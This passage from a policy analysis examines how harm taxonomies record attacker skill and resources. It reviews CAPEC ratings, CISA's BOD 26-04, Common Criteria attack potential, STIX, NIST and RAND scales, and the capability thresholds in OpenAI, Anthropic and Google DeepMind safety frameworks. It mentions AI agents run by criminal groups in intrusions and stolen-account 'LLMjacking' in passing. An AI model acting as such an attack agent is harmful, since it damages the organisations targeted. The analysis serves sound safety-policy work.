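For a policy writer, this is more useful than ATT&CK's description, but the skill rating doesn't fit the attack. The same entry makes the website optional and skips that step if the attacker phones the victim. A cold caller needs no knowledge of websites, and the entry doesn't mention imitating a particular person's voice. The rating also has no stated chance of success and no date of its own, so it isn't a complete attacker threshold.

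MITRE's *CAPEC-163*, on spear phishing, also lists the required skill as "medium", because the attacker needs specific knowledge of the victims, such as which bank they use. MITRE last changed that field in August 2017, though it has edited other parts of the entry six times since, most recently in January 2023. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to take over the work of researching victims, so this rating needs a review.

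MITRE's *CAPEC-66* covers SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input fields. The entry's change history lists seven rounds of edits after 2014, none to the skill field. Leaving that field unchanged has probably done no harm here, since the rating is already "low".

No skill rating in the published CAPEC catalogue has changed since MITRE released version 3.9 on 24 January 2023. That is the last release listed in MITRE's *News & Events*, and MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9*, with 559 attack patterns, was still the current list in August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after version 3.9, so the ratings predate nearly all the models that attackers now use.

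Even when CAPEC was active, its editors mostly worked on things other than attacker skill and resource requirements. MITRE's *Differences between 3.8 and 3.9 Content* lists four new patterns and 56 modified ones, and most of the detailed changes involve links to other entries or to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. In the 2017 release, MITRE revised fields such as Required Resources across much of the catalogue, but it did so to make entries consistent with each other, not to check the values against new evidence.

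The design made the neglect hard to see. The spear-phishing page has a "last updated or reviewed" date of July 2018 at its foot, but the skill rating dates from 2017 and the latest edit from 2023. To find out how old the rating is, a reader has to search the list of edits for the field's name. A separate date beside the rating would not have made MITRE review it, but it would have shown readers that the rating had not been reviewed.

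### Keeping judgements apart until the decision

A US government directive shows how a policy can use separate, changeable judgements without first merging them into a score. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued in June, is a binding order that tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to patch software flaws. One reason it gives for the change in policy is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) presented the directive as a move away from CVSS severity scores.

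An agency answers four questions about each flaw. Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet? Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used? Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it? Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

The answers lead to a deadline. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations. Placing the deadlines with and without a KEV listing side by side makes the effect of the evidence visible:

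| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
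| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

CISA keeps severity separate from evidence of exploitation. Its table uses the amount of control an attacker gains for severity and KEV status for evidence, and it does not use CVSS scores. A KEV listing makes the requirement stricter in all eight rows. Going from partial to total control makes no difference in three of the eight comparisons, including both comparisons for a flaw that is neither exposed nor automatable.

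The deadline combines the separate inputs into one result. Six of the 16 combinations lead to "14 days", so an administrator who sees only the deadline can't tell whether it reflects actual attacks or an exposed machine with a serious flaw. The record therefore has to include the inputs as well as the deadline.

CERT/CC also gives each question its own version number, so it can redefine one question without issuing new versions of the others. It may soon need to redefine the question about automation, because AI agents that run several stages of an intrusion could change many answers from "no" to "yes". If nearly all the answers become "yes", half the table will go unused.

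A flaw enters the KEV catalogue only after someone has exploited it. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* quotes a Cisco researcher who wants agencies to also consider the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

### Which design suits a safety policy

BOD 26-04 also provides the best argument for leaving skill out of the taxonomy. CISA can order a repair within three days without determining whether the attackers are novices or a foreign intelligence service. The directive's criteria cover the flaw, the machine and what attackers have already done, and analysts can assess most of them from evidence. Skill is harder to judge because analysts have usually never met the attackers. Even Anthropic, which had the accounts' prompts, had to infer sophistication from how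 people phrased their requests.

An old skill rating can also do more damage than a missing one, because readers may use it without checking, when they would have known to look for a rating if none were given. CISA has observed that AI agents have changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques, which also favours a catalogue of behaviour. If AI eventually brings most thresholds down to the novice tier, maintainers will have spent years tracking a field that no longer distinguishes one entry from another.

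This argument largely holds for harms that are frequent and can be remedied quickly. A bank that sees voice fraud every day can base its safeguards on the number of cases and the losses, without knowing much about the callers' abilities.

Waiting for evidence of exploitation fails for harms that a policy must address before the first case. CISA can wait because a fix usually exists and an agency can install it within days. A deliberate release of smallpox has no such fix, and a catalogue of known releases would stay empty until it was too late. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model must judge in advance who could newly cause a harm with its help. If the taxonomy gives no threshold, the developer still has to assume one, and auditors may never see it. Such an assumption about smallpox went unrevised for years.

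Holding skill constant doesn't solve this either. It works well in a safety taxonomy for comparing how bad two harms would be. But a policy that assumes an expert attacker throughout can't record when novices become able to carry out an attack that once required an expert, and that is the most important change for it to track.

A safety policy is therefore best served by entries that describe only the harm, as ATT&CK's describe only behaviour, with attacker thresholds in a dated layer. The layer holds one or more records for each entry, linked by the entry's identifier. For voice-cloning fraud, a record might look like this:

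| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | Voice-cloning fraud |
| Actor tier | Novice working alone (inferred) |
| Resources | Consumer cloning service; about four minutes of recorded speech |
| Success | Listener mistakes a cloned sentence for a human voice; better than even chance |
| As of | 8 October 2024 |
| Evidence | Listening experiment by Lavan and colleagues |
| Expiry date | 8 October 2025 |

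After the expiry date, nobody may rely on the threshold until someone has reviewed it. Under the one-year period used here as an example, the record has already lapsed, and a reader can see that immediately, without going through an edit history as in CAPEC. When the maintainer reviews the threshold, they add a new record above the old one. The definition of voice-cloning fraud stays the same, so incident counts based on it remain comparable. An auditor can also look up which threshold was in force on the day a developer released a model.

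If thresholds are kept in a separate layer, people will copy entries without their records, just as some readers of CVSS look only at the total score. A maintainer can also neglect the layer as easily as MITRE neglected the skill fields in CAPEC. A taxonomy with 82 risks, like the one for synthetic voices by Sharma and colleagues, would need 164 reviews a year if every threshold expired after six months. The maintainer can reduce that number by keeping records only for entries where a different threshold would change what the policy requires, and marking the rest "not assessed".

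## Putting skill and resources on a scale

The sample record for voice-cloning fraud gives the actor tier as "novice" and describes the resources in a line of free text. A second maintainer might call the same attacker a "trained individual", and nobody could reliably compare the resources with those in another entry. A shared scale would help with both problems. Several exist, but they measure different things. Common Criteria rates an attack, STIX and NIST SP 800-30 rate the people behind it, and RAND rates a whole operation.

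### Common Criteria attack potential

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards, passport chips and firewalls. When a laboratory finds a weakness, it has to decide whether the attackers the product should withstand could exploit it. It scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points, and the total is the attack potential. These are the points in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the scheme's free evaluation manual:

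| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack is impossible) |
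| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

"Knowledge" covers design information, ranging from what anyone can find online (public) to what only a few of the developer's staff know (critical). The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up.

| Total | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
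| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

The manual has the same content as the 2022 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). ISO (2026) published a new edition in May 2026, so a taxonomy that borrows the points should name the edition they came from.

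Suppose that breaking into an electronic door lock takes an expert up to two months, with public information, easy access and standard equipment. The sum is 6 + 7 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 14, which is Moderate. If a model's help lets a proficient person do it within a week, the sum falls to 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is Basic.

The attack has become easier, but neither the total nor the rating shows in what way. Two other cases make the problem clearer:

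| Case | Expertise | Time | Other factors | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | Moderate |
| The model lowers only the expertise needed | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| The model only saves time | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Basic |
| The model does both | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Basic |

If the model only makes the expert faster, the rating falls all the way to Basic even though the attack still needs an expert. A layman who needed two months would also score 8. The difference matters a lot for a safety policy because there are far more laymen than experts. Common Criteria deals with this by requiring evaluators to report the level and points for each factor. A taxonomy that borrows the scale should do the same and treat the total as optional.

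The time factor also has a floor, because any attack that takes less than a day gets zero points for time. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE about an intrusion in which an AI agent working for a group called VAULT PANDA ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. The intrusion would get the same time score if it had taken 20 hours.

Anyone using Common Criteria to rate attacks that use AI also risks counting the model's help twice. Evaluators use "attack potential" both for what an attacker has and for what a product can resist, as Ruiz Gualda (2009) explains in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*. The manual accepts that readily available information may substantially enhance an attacker's potential. A maintainer could therefore record a model's help as a lower requirement for the attack, as a more capable attacker, or mistakenly as both. In an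 attacker threshold, the tier should describe the person without the model, and a separate field should name the model.

#### Costs without a column

The table has no column for the number of people. Several proficient people together score 3, the same as one, and "multiple experts" applies only when different steps need different specialities. The table also has no column for the chance of success or for attacks made up of several parts. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, says existing ratings do "not really" consider such attacks.

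The manual also leaves out money and computing power, except where they affect the equipment rating. For example, it treats hundreds of computers linked over the internet as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points, but an attacker who rents a model through an ordinary account would probably get 0. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. The score would be the same whether running the agents cost $50 or $50,000.

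That bill may now be the main limit on such attacks. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises a CrowdStrike report on AI-run intrusions, published on 21 October 2026. The report covers four groups whose agents made decisions and executed commands. Two groups had sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and outside systems. The other two had simpler harnesses but still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up an AI-run campaign is the token budget, not engineering complexity. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

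Four groups are a small sample, and a simple harness doesn't prove that its operator was unskilled. The conclusion is also about scaling, which affects the expected number of cases but not the threshold.

Money can lower a threshold when it buys more attempts at the same target. Suppose a novice's agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt and each attempt uses $400 of tokens. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, provided the attempts are independent and failures don't alert the target. Six attempts give 47% and seven give 52%. With a success cut-off of 50%, the threshold is a novice with $2,800, and a novice with $400 doesn't meet it even if they are equally skilled.

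### How the smart-card industry updates its ratings

Smart-card specialists have adapted attack potential to their own products and updated it for more than a decade. Their separate guide had reached version 2.9 by 2013 (Common Criteria, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*) and version 3.1 by 2020 (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also publishes an edition. Its related guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), came out 18 months after the August 2023 edition.

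Some revisions change the scale itself. The highest level for time was "more than one month" in the 2013 guide and more than four months in GlobalPlatform's 2026 summary. Evaluators can now distinguish between long attacks that used to share a level.

The guide also scores each attack twice, once for *identification* (developing the attack and showing that it succeeds) and once for *exploitation* (repeating it on another card with the resulting instructions). An attack that requires multiple experts gets 7 points for expertise in identification and 6 in exploitation, for a total of 13. If someone then publishes a script that a layman can follow, the exploitation points fall to 0 and the total falls to 7.

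The remaining 7 points are for work that the next attacker does not have to repeat. Adding the scores for the two phases makes sense when a laboratory is judging a new product, because somebody has to find the attack first. In a harm taxonomy, the total can make a published method look harder to use than it is. GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding in 2025, while criminals in 2026 could use ARTEX. An attacker threshold should therefore give the skill and resources needed to invent an attack until the method is public, and those needed to repeat it afterwards.

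Equipment also gets easier to obtain. The general manual lists power-analysis tools, which help an attacker work out a chip's secrets from its electricity use, as an example of specialised equipment. Open-source boards now do some of this work for a few hundred dollars. The smart-card guide sorts common tools into classes but leaves evaluators to judge the boundaries case by case, depending on the state of the art and the cost. If evaluators moved a tool from specialised to standard, every attack that relied on it would score 4 points lower under the general table, even if nobody had improved the attack.

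Test results also go out of date. A card maker can reuse the laboratory's report on a chip when it seeks certification for a card built on that chip. Once the report is more than 18 months old, the certification body expects the laboratory to check the chip again against current attacks. The original certificate doesn't change, because it describes the chip's resistance on the day of issue. Similarly, a threshold recorded with a date and an expiry date remains a record of the assessment made on that date, but needs to be checked again once it expires.

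The precedent has limits, since nobody can test a smallpox release the way a laboratory can buy a hundred cards and attack them. The industry also keeps its detailed catalogue of attacks confidential, so outsiders can't check most of the individual ratings. A public taxonomy will usually have to show more of its evidence than the industry does, or explain why it can't.

Other technical fields also have their own versions. EURO-MILS, a European project on systems that keep programs strictly apart, refined all five factors for its technology because the general manual is not specific to any one. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the ISO working group responsible for these standards, has started a project on applying attack potential to products based on deep learning. Judging by its title, the project covers attacks on AI systems, so it may be of little use for rating attackers who use AI against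 other targets.

### Scales that rate the attacker or the operation

STIX is a format that security teams use to exchange information about threats. The standards body OASIS published version 2.1 in 2021. It has two suggested vocabularies for describing a threat actor:

- Sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator, strategic.
- Resource level: individual, club, contest, team, organization, government.

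The sophistication labels depend heavily on who makes the tools. A "minimal" actor runs other people's programs without fully understanding them, while an "advanced" one can write tools for publicly known flaws. Someone who asks a model to write the tool fits both descriptions. The top two labels depend on more than skill. "Innovator" implies a well-funded team, and "strategic" is for states that can tamper with products before they reach the customer.

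STIX also links skill to resources, since a given resource level implies at least a certain sophistication. This was a reasonable shortcut when attackers got skill by hiring skilled people, but it doesn't fit an individual with a capable agent. The resource labels describe forms of organisation. A "contest", for instance, is a short-lived group with a single goal, and the label doesn't indicate how much money its members have.

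SP 800-30, the 2012 risk assessment guide from the US standards agency NIST, rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting in separate tables, so strong motivation doesn't raise an amateur's capability rating. But the capability table combines expertise, resources and opportunity into a single rating from "very low" to "very high", with no obvious place for a rich beginner or an expert without money. Each rating also covers a range of numbers. "Moderate" runs from 21 to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100, so an attacker could become much more capable without leaving that level.

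RAND's scale is the most concrete about resources. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute defined five operational capacity levels to help AI developers protect the files that contain a trained model. Each level compares an operation with a number of people, a period and a budget:

| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
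| OC1 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

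The levels also differ in the infrastructure the attackers already have, and OC3 includes threats from insiders.

People, time and money rise together on this scale, but they may not when an attacker uses AI. Suppose one person spends $50,000 on tokens and, over a weekend, runs agents that do the work of ten professionals. The headcount and time fit OC1, but the budget is above the limit for OC2. Because RAND's levels describe what an operation is "comparable to", this one is probably OC3. That rating is useful to a company deciding how strong its defences should be. It is less useful for an attacker threshold, because the level stays at OC3 even though one person can now carry out the operation.

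The names of levels don't transfer between scales either. "Expert" is the third of four levels in Common Criteria and the fifth of seven in STIX, and "moderate" in NIST's table is unrelated to Common Criteria's Moderate attack potential. A taxonomy that imports ratings should record the name of the scale with each rating.

None of these scales can serve as an attacker threshold by itself, but a record can draw on each of them. Common Criteria provides the separate factors, NIST shows why intent needs to stay out of a capability rating, and RAND shows that numbers of people, days and dollars are clearer than adjectives. STIX is mainly worth using when a maintainer exchanges data with security teams that already use it.

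### Labels, numbers and ranges

Ordinal labels such as "novice" and "expert" rank attackers without specifying how far apart they are. They suit skill, which has no natural unit, and converting them to points doesn't create one. In the Common Criteria table, moving from layman to proficient adds 3 points, and so does moving from one month of work to two. A committee chose those values because they gave sensible results for security products, without measuring whether the added training is equivalent to a month of work.

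Team size, time, money and compute have units, so the record should give them as numbers. "Low cost" may mean $20 to one maintainer and $20,000 to another, and its meaning will change as prices fall.

A single number often implies more precision than the evidence supports, and a range is better if the record explains what it means. "One to eight weeks" could mean that fast attackers take one week and slow ones eight, or that the maintainer doesn't know how long the attack takes. More research would narrow the second kind of range but might leave the first unchanged. If a range crosses a limit in the policy, the policy has to specify which end counts. For a catastrophic harm, it should normally be the end that represents an easier attack.

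Ranges don't show how skill and resources trade off against each other. The formal definition of a threshold treats the two as one quantity, but an expert with $500 and a novice with $20,000 of tokens may both reach the cut-off, and neither combination is simply "lower" than the other. The maintainer should write a separate record for each route. Combining the lowest skill with the lowest budget would describe a novice with $500, who might have no chance of succeeding.

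#### Weakest or typical attacker

A threshold has to describe the weakest attacker who reaches the cut-off, because that is the level at which a safeguard stops being enough. Incident reports, however, mostly describe typical attackers. If organised gangs commit 90 of 100 recorded frauds, entering "gang" as the tier would set the threshold too high, because the other ten cases show that individuals can do it too.

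The threshold includes a stated chance of success so that the weakest attacker who has ever succeeded doesn't set it. A teenager who succeeded once may have been lucky, or may have had help that the report of the attack doesn't mention.

The best objection to a cut-off is that many weak attackers can be dangerous together. If 200 novices each have a 1% chance of causing a harm, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A record with a 50% cut-off would correctly show that novices don't meet the threshold, but a policy that relied on it could still fail. The taxonomy should therefore use a much lower cut-off for catastrophic harms. It also needs an estimate of how many people might try, but that should be recorded with the expected number of cases.

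### The record, field by field

The table lists the fields a threshold record needs. The taxonomy should define the actor tiers once for all its entries, since AI developers don't agree on what a novice is.

| Field | Why it is there | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Actor tier | Safeguards depend on who could cause the harm | Entering whoever carried out a known attack, such as "state" for GTG-1002, instead of the least capable actor who could |
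| Team size | A lone attacker has no accomplices who might talk or refuse | Counting AI agents as people |
| Time | Long preparation gives others a chance to notice | Timing only the final attack |
| Money | Some attackers can't pay | Entering the price of a subscription and omitting failed attempts |
| Compute | The amount needed changes separately from its price | Entering the compute used to train the model |
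| Equipment | Some tools are scarce or controlled | Writing "standard" for free software that only an expert can set up |
| Hands-on skill | Someone may have to do physical work that a model can only explain | Copying the actor tier |
| Access | Skill can't always replace an account, a restricted material or an insider | Leaving it blank because the testers already had access |
| Chance of success | A threshold without a cut-off can't be checked | Not stating whether the chance is per attempt, or whether it covers the whole harm |
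| Baseline and model assumed | The same person has different chances with different tools | Writing "a frontier model" without a version |
| Date | The judgement applies to the tools of a particular time | Using the publication date of the evidence |
| Evidence grade | Readers need to know what kind of support the value has | Grading the reputation of the source |
| Confidence | The maintainer may doubt even good evidence | Copying the chance of success |
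| Expiry date | It forces a review | Giving every entry the same date |

Money and compute need separate fields because attackers don't always pay for the compute they use. In "LLMjacking", they run models through stolen accounts and the owners get the bill. CrowdStrike (2026) describes one campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Those attackers needed a great deal of compute and perhaps very little money. The record should give the compute in tokens or hours of hardware use, and the money as the cost of the cheapest realistic way to get that compute. If the cheapest way is theft, the record should include this in the access field.

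The name of an attacker's tool is more useful to record than its class. Google Threat Intelligence Group, for example, calls ARTEX and similar packages "agentic pentesting frameworks", meaning software that tests a network's defences by attacking it. If the record names ARTEX, a later reviewer can check whether it has become easier to install or whether its developer has restricted it.

Hands-on skill matters most for biological and chemical harms. Even if a model explains a laboratory procedure perfectly, the person following it may contaminate every sample. Specialists often fill in this field and may underrate the skill required, so it helps to ask someone who recently learned the procedure how long that took. For a purely digital harm, the entry can be "none".

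The model field should give the version, the agent software and the state of the safeguards. Testers often use a model whose safeguards the developer has switched off, which an ordinary attacker may be unable to get. Smart-card evaluators have a similar problem with "open samples", chips whose secrets the laboratory already knows. These make an attack much easier to develop, and ENISA's guide has a section on how to use them and how to rate the resulting attacks. A threshold record should at least state which kind of model the testers used and whether the attacker could get it.

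A simple evidence grade could have four levels:

- **A**: people from the stated tier attempted the task under observation.
- **B**: researchers or a model working alone stood in for the attackers.
- **C**: the maintainer inferred the value from real incidents.
- **D**: experts gave their opinion.

The voice-cloning threshold would get a B, because researchers made the clones. The WHO committee's sentence about horsepox would also get a B for an experienced laboratory, because one had done the work, but a D at best for anyone less skilled. The grades describe the kind of evidence, not its quality. A well-documented series of incidents can be more convincing than a small experiment, and the maintainer can record that in the confidence field.

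Confidence and chance of success are both probabilities, and people easily confuse them. A complete statement might be "We are 70% confident that a novice has at least a 50% chance of success." New evidence could raise the 70% to 90% without making the attack any easier.

The expiry date should depend on how soon the value could become wrong. Geller reports that CrowdStrike warns low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. This forecast can't justify lowering a threshold now, but it is a good reason not to give a cyber entry an expiry date two years away. An entry whose main obstacle is a scarce material may stay accurate for longer.

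Fourteen fields are a lot to fill in, even if a maintainer keeps records only for the entries that affect the policy. Common Criteria evaluators face a similar burden, and their manual lets them skip the calculation unless there is some doubt about whether an attacker below the required level could exploit the weakness. Similarly, a taxonomy can require only the tier, the chance of success, the model assumed, the date, the evidence grade and the expiry date when it is clear which side of a policy limit a threshold falls on.

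## How AI safety policies describe the attacker, and who may change the description

AI developers define "novice" differently, so a maintainer who adopts an actor tier from a company's policy also adopts that company's assumptions. Three well-known frontier safety frameworks come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 but was still applying the April 2025 text in September, and no third version seems to have appeared since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's page for the policy (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

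These companies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A maintainer can derive an attacker threshold (the skill and resources a person needs) from a capability threshold only if the capability threshold specifies the kind of person the model would help.

### Biological and chemical thresholds

| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
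| OpenAI, High | "Novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables the novice to create the threat | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | Enabling the expert to develop the threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel biological one | None stated |
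| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helping them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit | Events at least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
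| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | None stated |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Google DeepMind row paraphrases version 3.0, from September 2025, so anyone who copies it into a record should check it against version 3.1.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's lowest tier covers a person with no training. Both tiers are closer to a "trained individual" than to a novice in the ordinary sense. The two definitions also differ. A software engineer who has never studied biology has the kind of degree Anthropic mentions, but probably lacks the *relevant* background in OpenAI's definition.

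The companies' thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating the threat, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. A model that helped with production but not deployment could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

None of the five rows gives the attacker's chance of success. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" don't specify a success rate either, so whoever applies the policy has to decide each time what rate they imply.

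Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most useful one for a taxonomy to copy. It specifies the attacking team's money and training, the number of specialists the model would have to replace, the size of the harm and the date of the baseline, although several of these are only examples. Google DeepMind's row describes resources but not skill. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0) identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause that harm.

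### Cyber thresholds

| Threshold | What the model can do | Actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None named | "Existing", without a date |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks given only a goal | None named | None stated |
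| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | None named | None stated |

No cyber threshold in these policies names an attacker. That makes some sense for OpenAI's, because a model that needs no human intervention could do the work for anyone who has access to it. But it means a maintainer has to infer an actor tier instead of copying one from the policies.

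OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra the first model to reach that level. Any entry whose threshold rests on the difficulty of finding and exploiting unknown flaws therefore needs a review. The designation alone doesn't justify lowering the threshold to "novice", because OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software. An outside attacker might have neither, and would still have to pay for the computing.

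Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, which is surprising because the company's own investigators documented the GTG-1002 intrusions. The company restricts the policy to risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other harms through its usage rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that cyber attacks alone may not be catastrophic enough but still finds their exclusion odd. A taxonomy therefore cannot treat a harm's absence from a company's thresholds as evidence that the harm requires a skilled attacker.

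### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's comparison with tools from 2021 is a fixed baseline. It appears in the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and as an example in the rules for choosing which risks to track. Those rules require that the same kind of attacker could not have caused the harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. A developer using a moving baseline instead compares each model with whatever attackers can already use.

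In this hypothetical example, a developer requires extra safeguards when a model raises novices' chance of causing a certain harm by at least 10 percentage points. Five models come out in turn, each helping novices slightly more than the last.

| Tools | Novices who succeed | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
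| Model B | 9% | 7 points | 4 points |
| Model C | 13% | 11 points | 4 points |
| Model D | 18% | 16 points | 5 points |
| Model E | 24% | 22 points | 6 points |

Model C triggers the safeguards under the fixed baseline, but no model triggers them under the moving baseline, even though novices succeed 12 times as often with model E as they did in 2021. Each comparison with the moving baseline is accurate, but none measures the total gain since 2021.

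The baseline year also affects the result. If model A was the best model of 2023, a developer that uses Anthropic's 2023 baseline measures a gain of only 8 points for model C and 13 for model D, so the safeguards take effect one model later. OpenAI's framework mixes dates, since it measures AI self-improvement against the work of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Its cyber threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date, so one evaluator could reasonably read the phrase as a fixed baseline from April 2025 and another as a moving one.

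A fixed baseline also has faults. Suppose a small company releases model F after model E, and novices succeed 14% of the time with model F. That is 12 points more than with 2021 tools, so model F triggers the safeguards. But if anyone can already use model E, withholding model F protects nobody. The comparison also gets harder to make each year. Ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI, so testers running uplift trials can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021.

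#### What attackers can really get

A moving baseline should include only the help attackers can obtain. Suppose models A to D all have safeguards that hold novices to a 4% success rate. Comparing model E with model D in the laboratory, with safeguards off, gives a gain of 6 points. Releasing model E without safeguards would raise novices from 4% to 24%, a gain of 20 points. A developer that used the laboratory figure would be including help from model D that nobody can get in the baseline.

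The companies do let a moving baseline affect how much protection they apply. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs explicit approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

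Both comparisons are useful because the fixed baseline shows how much more capable attackers have become, while the moving one shows how much difference a particular release would make. A record can include both comparisons, with their dates.

With a cut-off of 20%, the attacker threshold falls to the novice tier when novices can use model E at full strength. Neither gain determines the threshold, so a policy that tracks only each model's gain over its predecessor could miss this drop.

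### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

Two sets of public rules now cover many of the same topics. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI wrote a separate document for both, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as a response to emerging legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

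| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Malicious actors", with no tier | None named |
| Weapons help that counts | Significantly lowering barriers to entry, or increasing the possible impact | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyber help that counts | The same test, for large-scale sophisticated attacks | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
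| Baseline | Not fixed | Excludes information already public in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model |
| Changes to the framework | A change log with reasons | Publication with a justification within 30 days of a material change |

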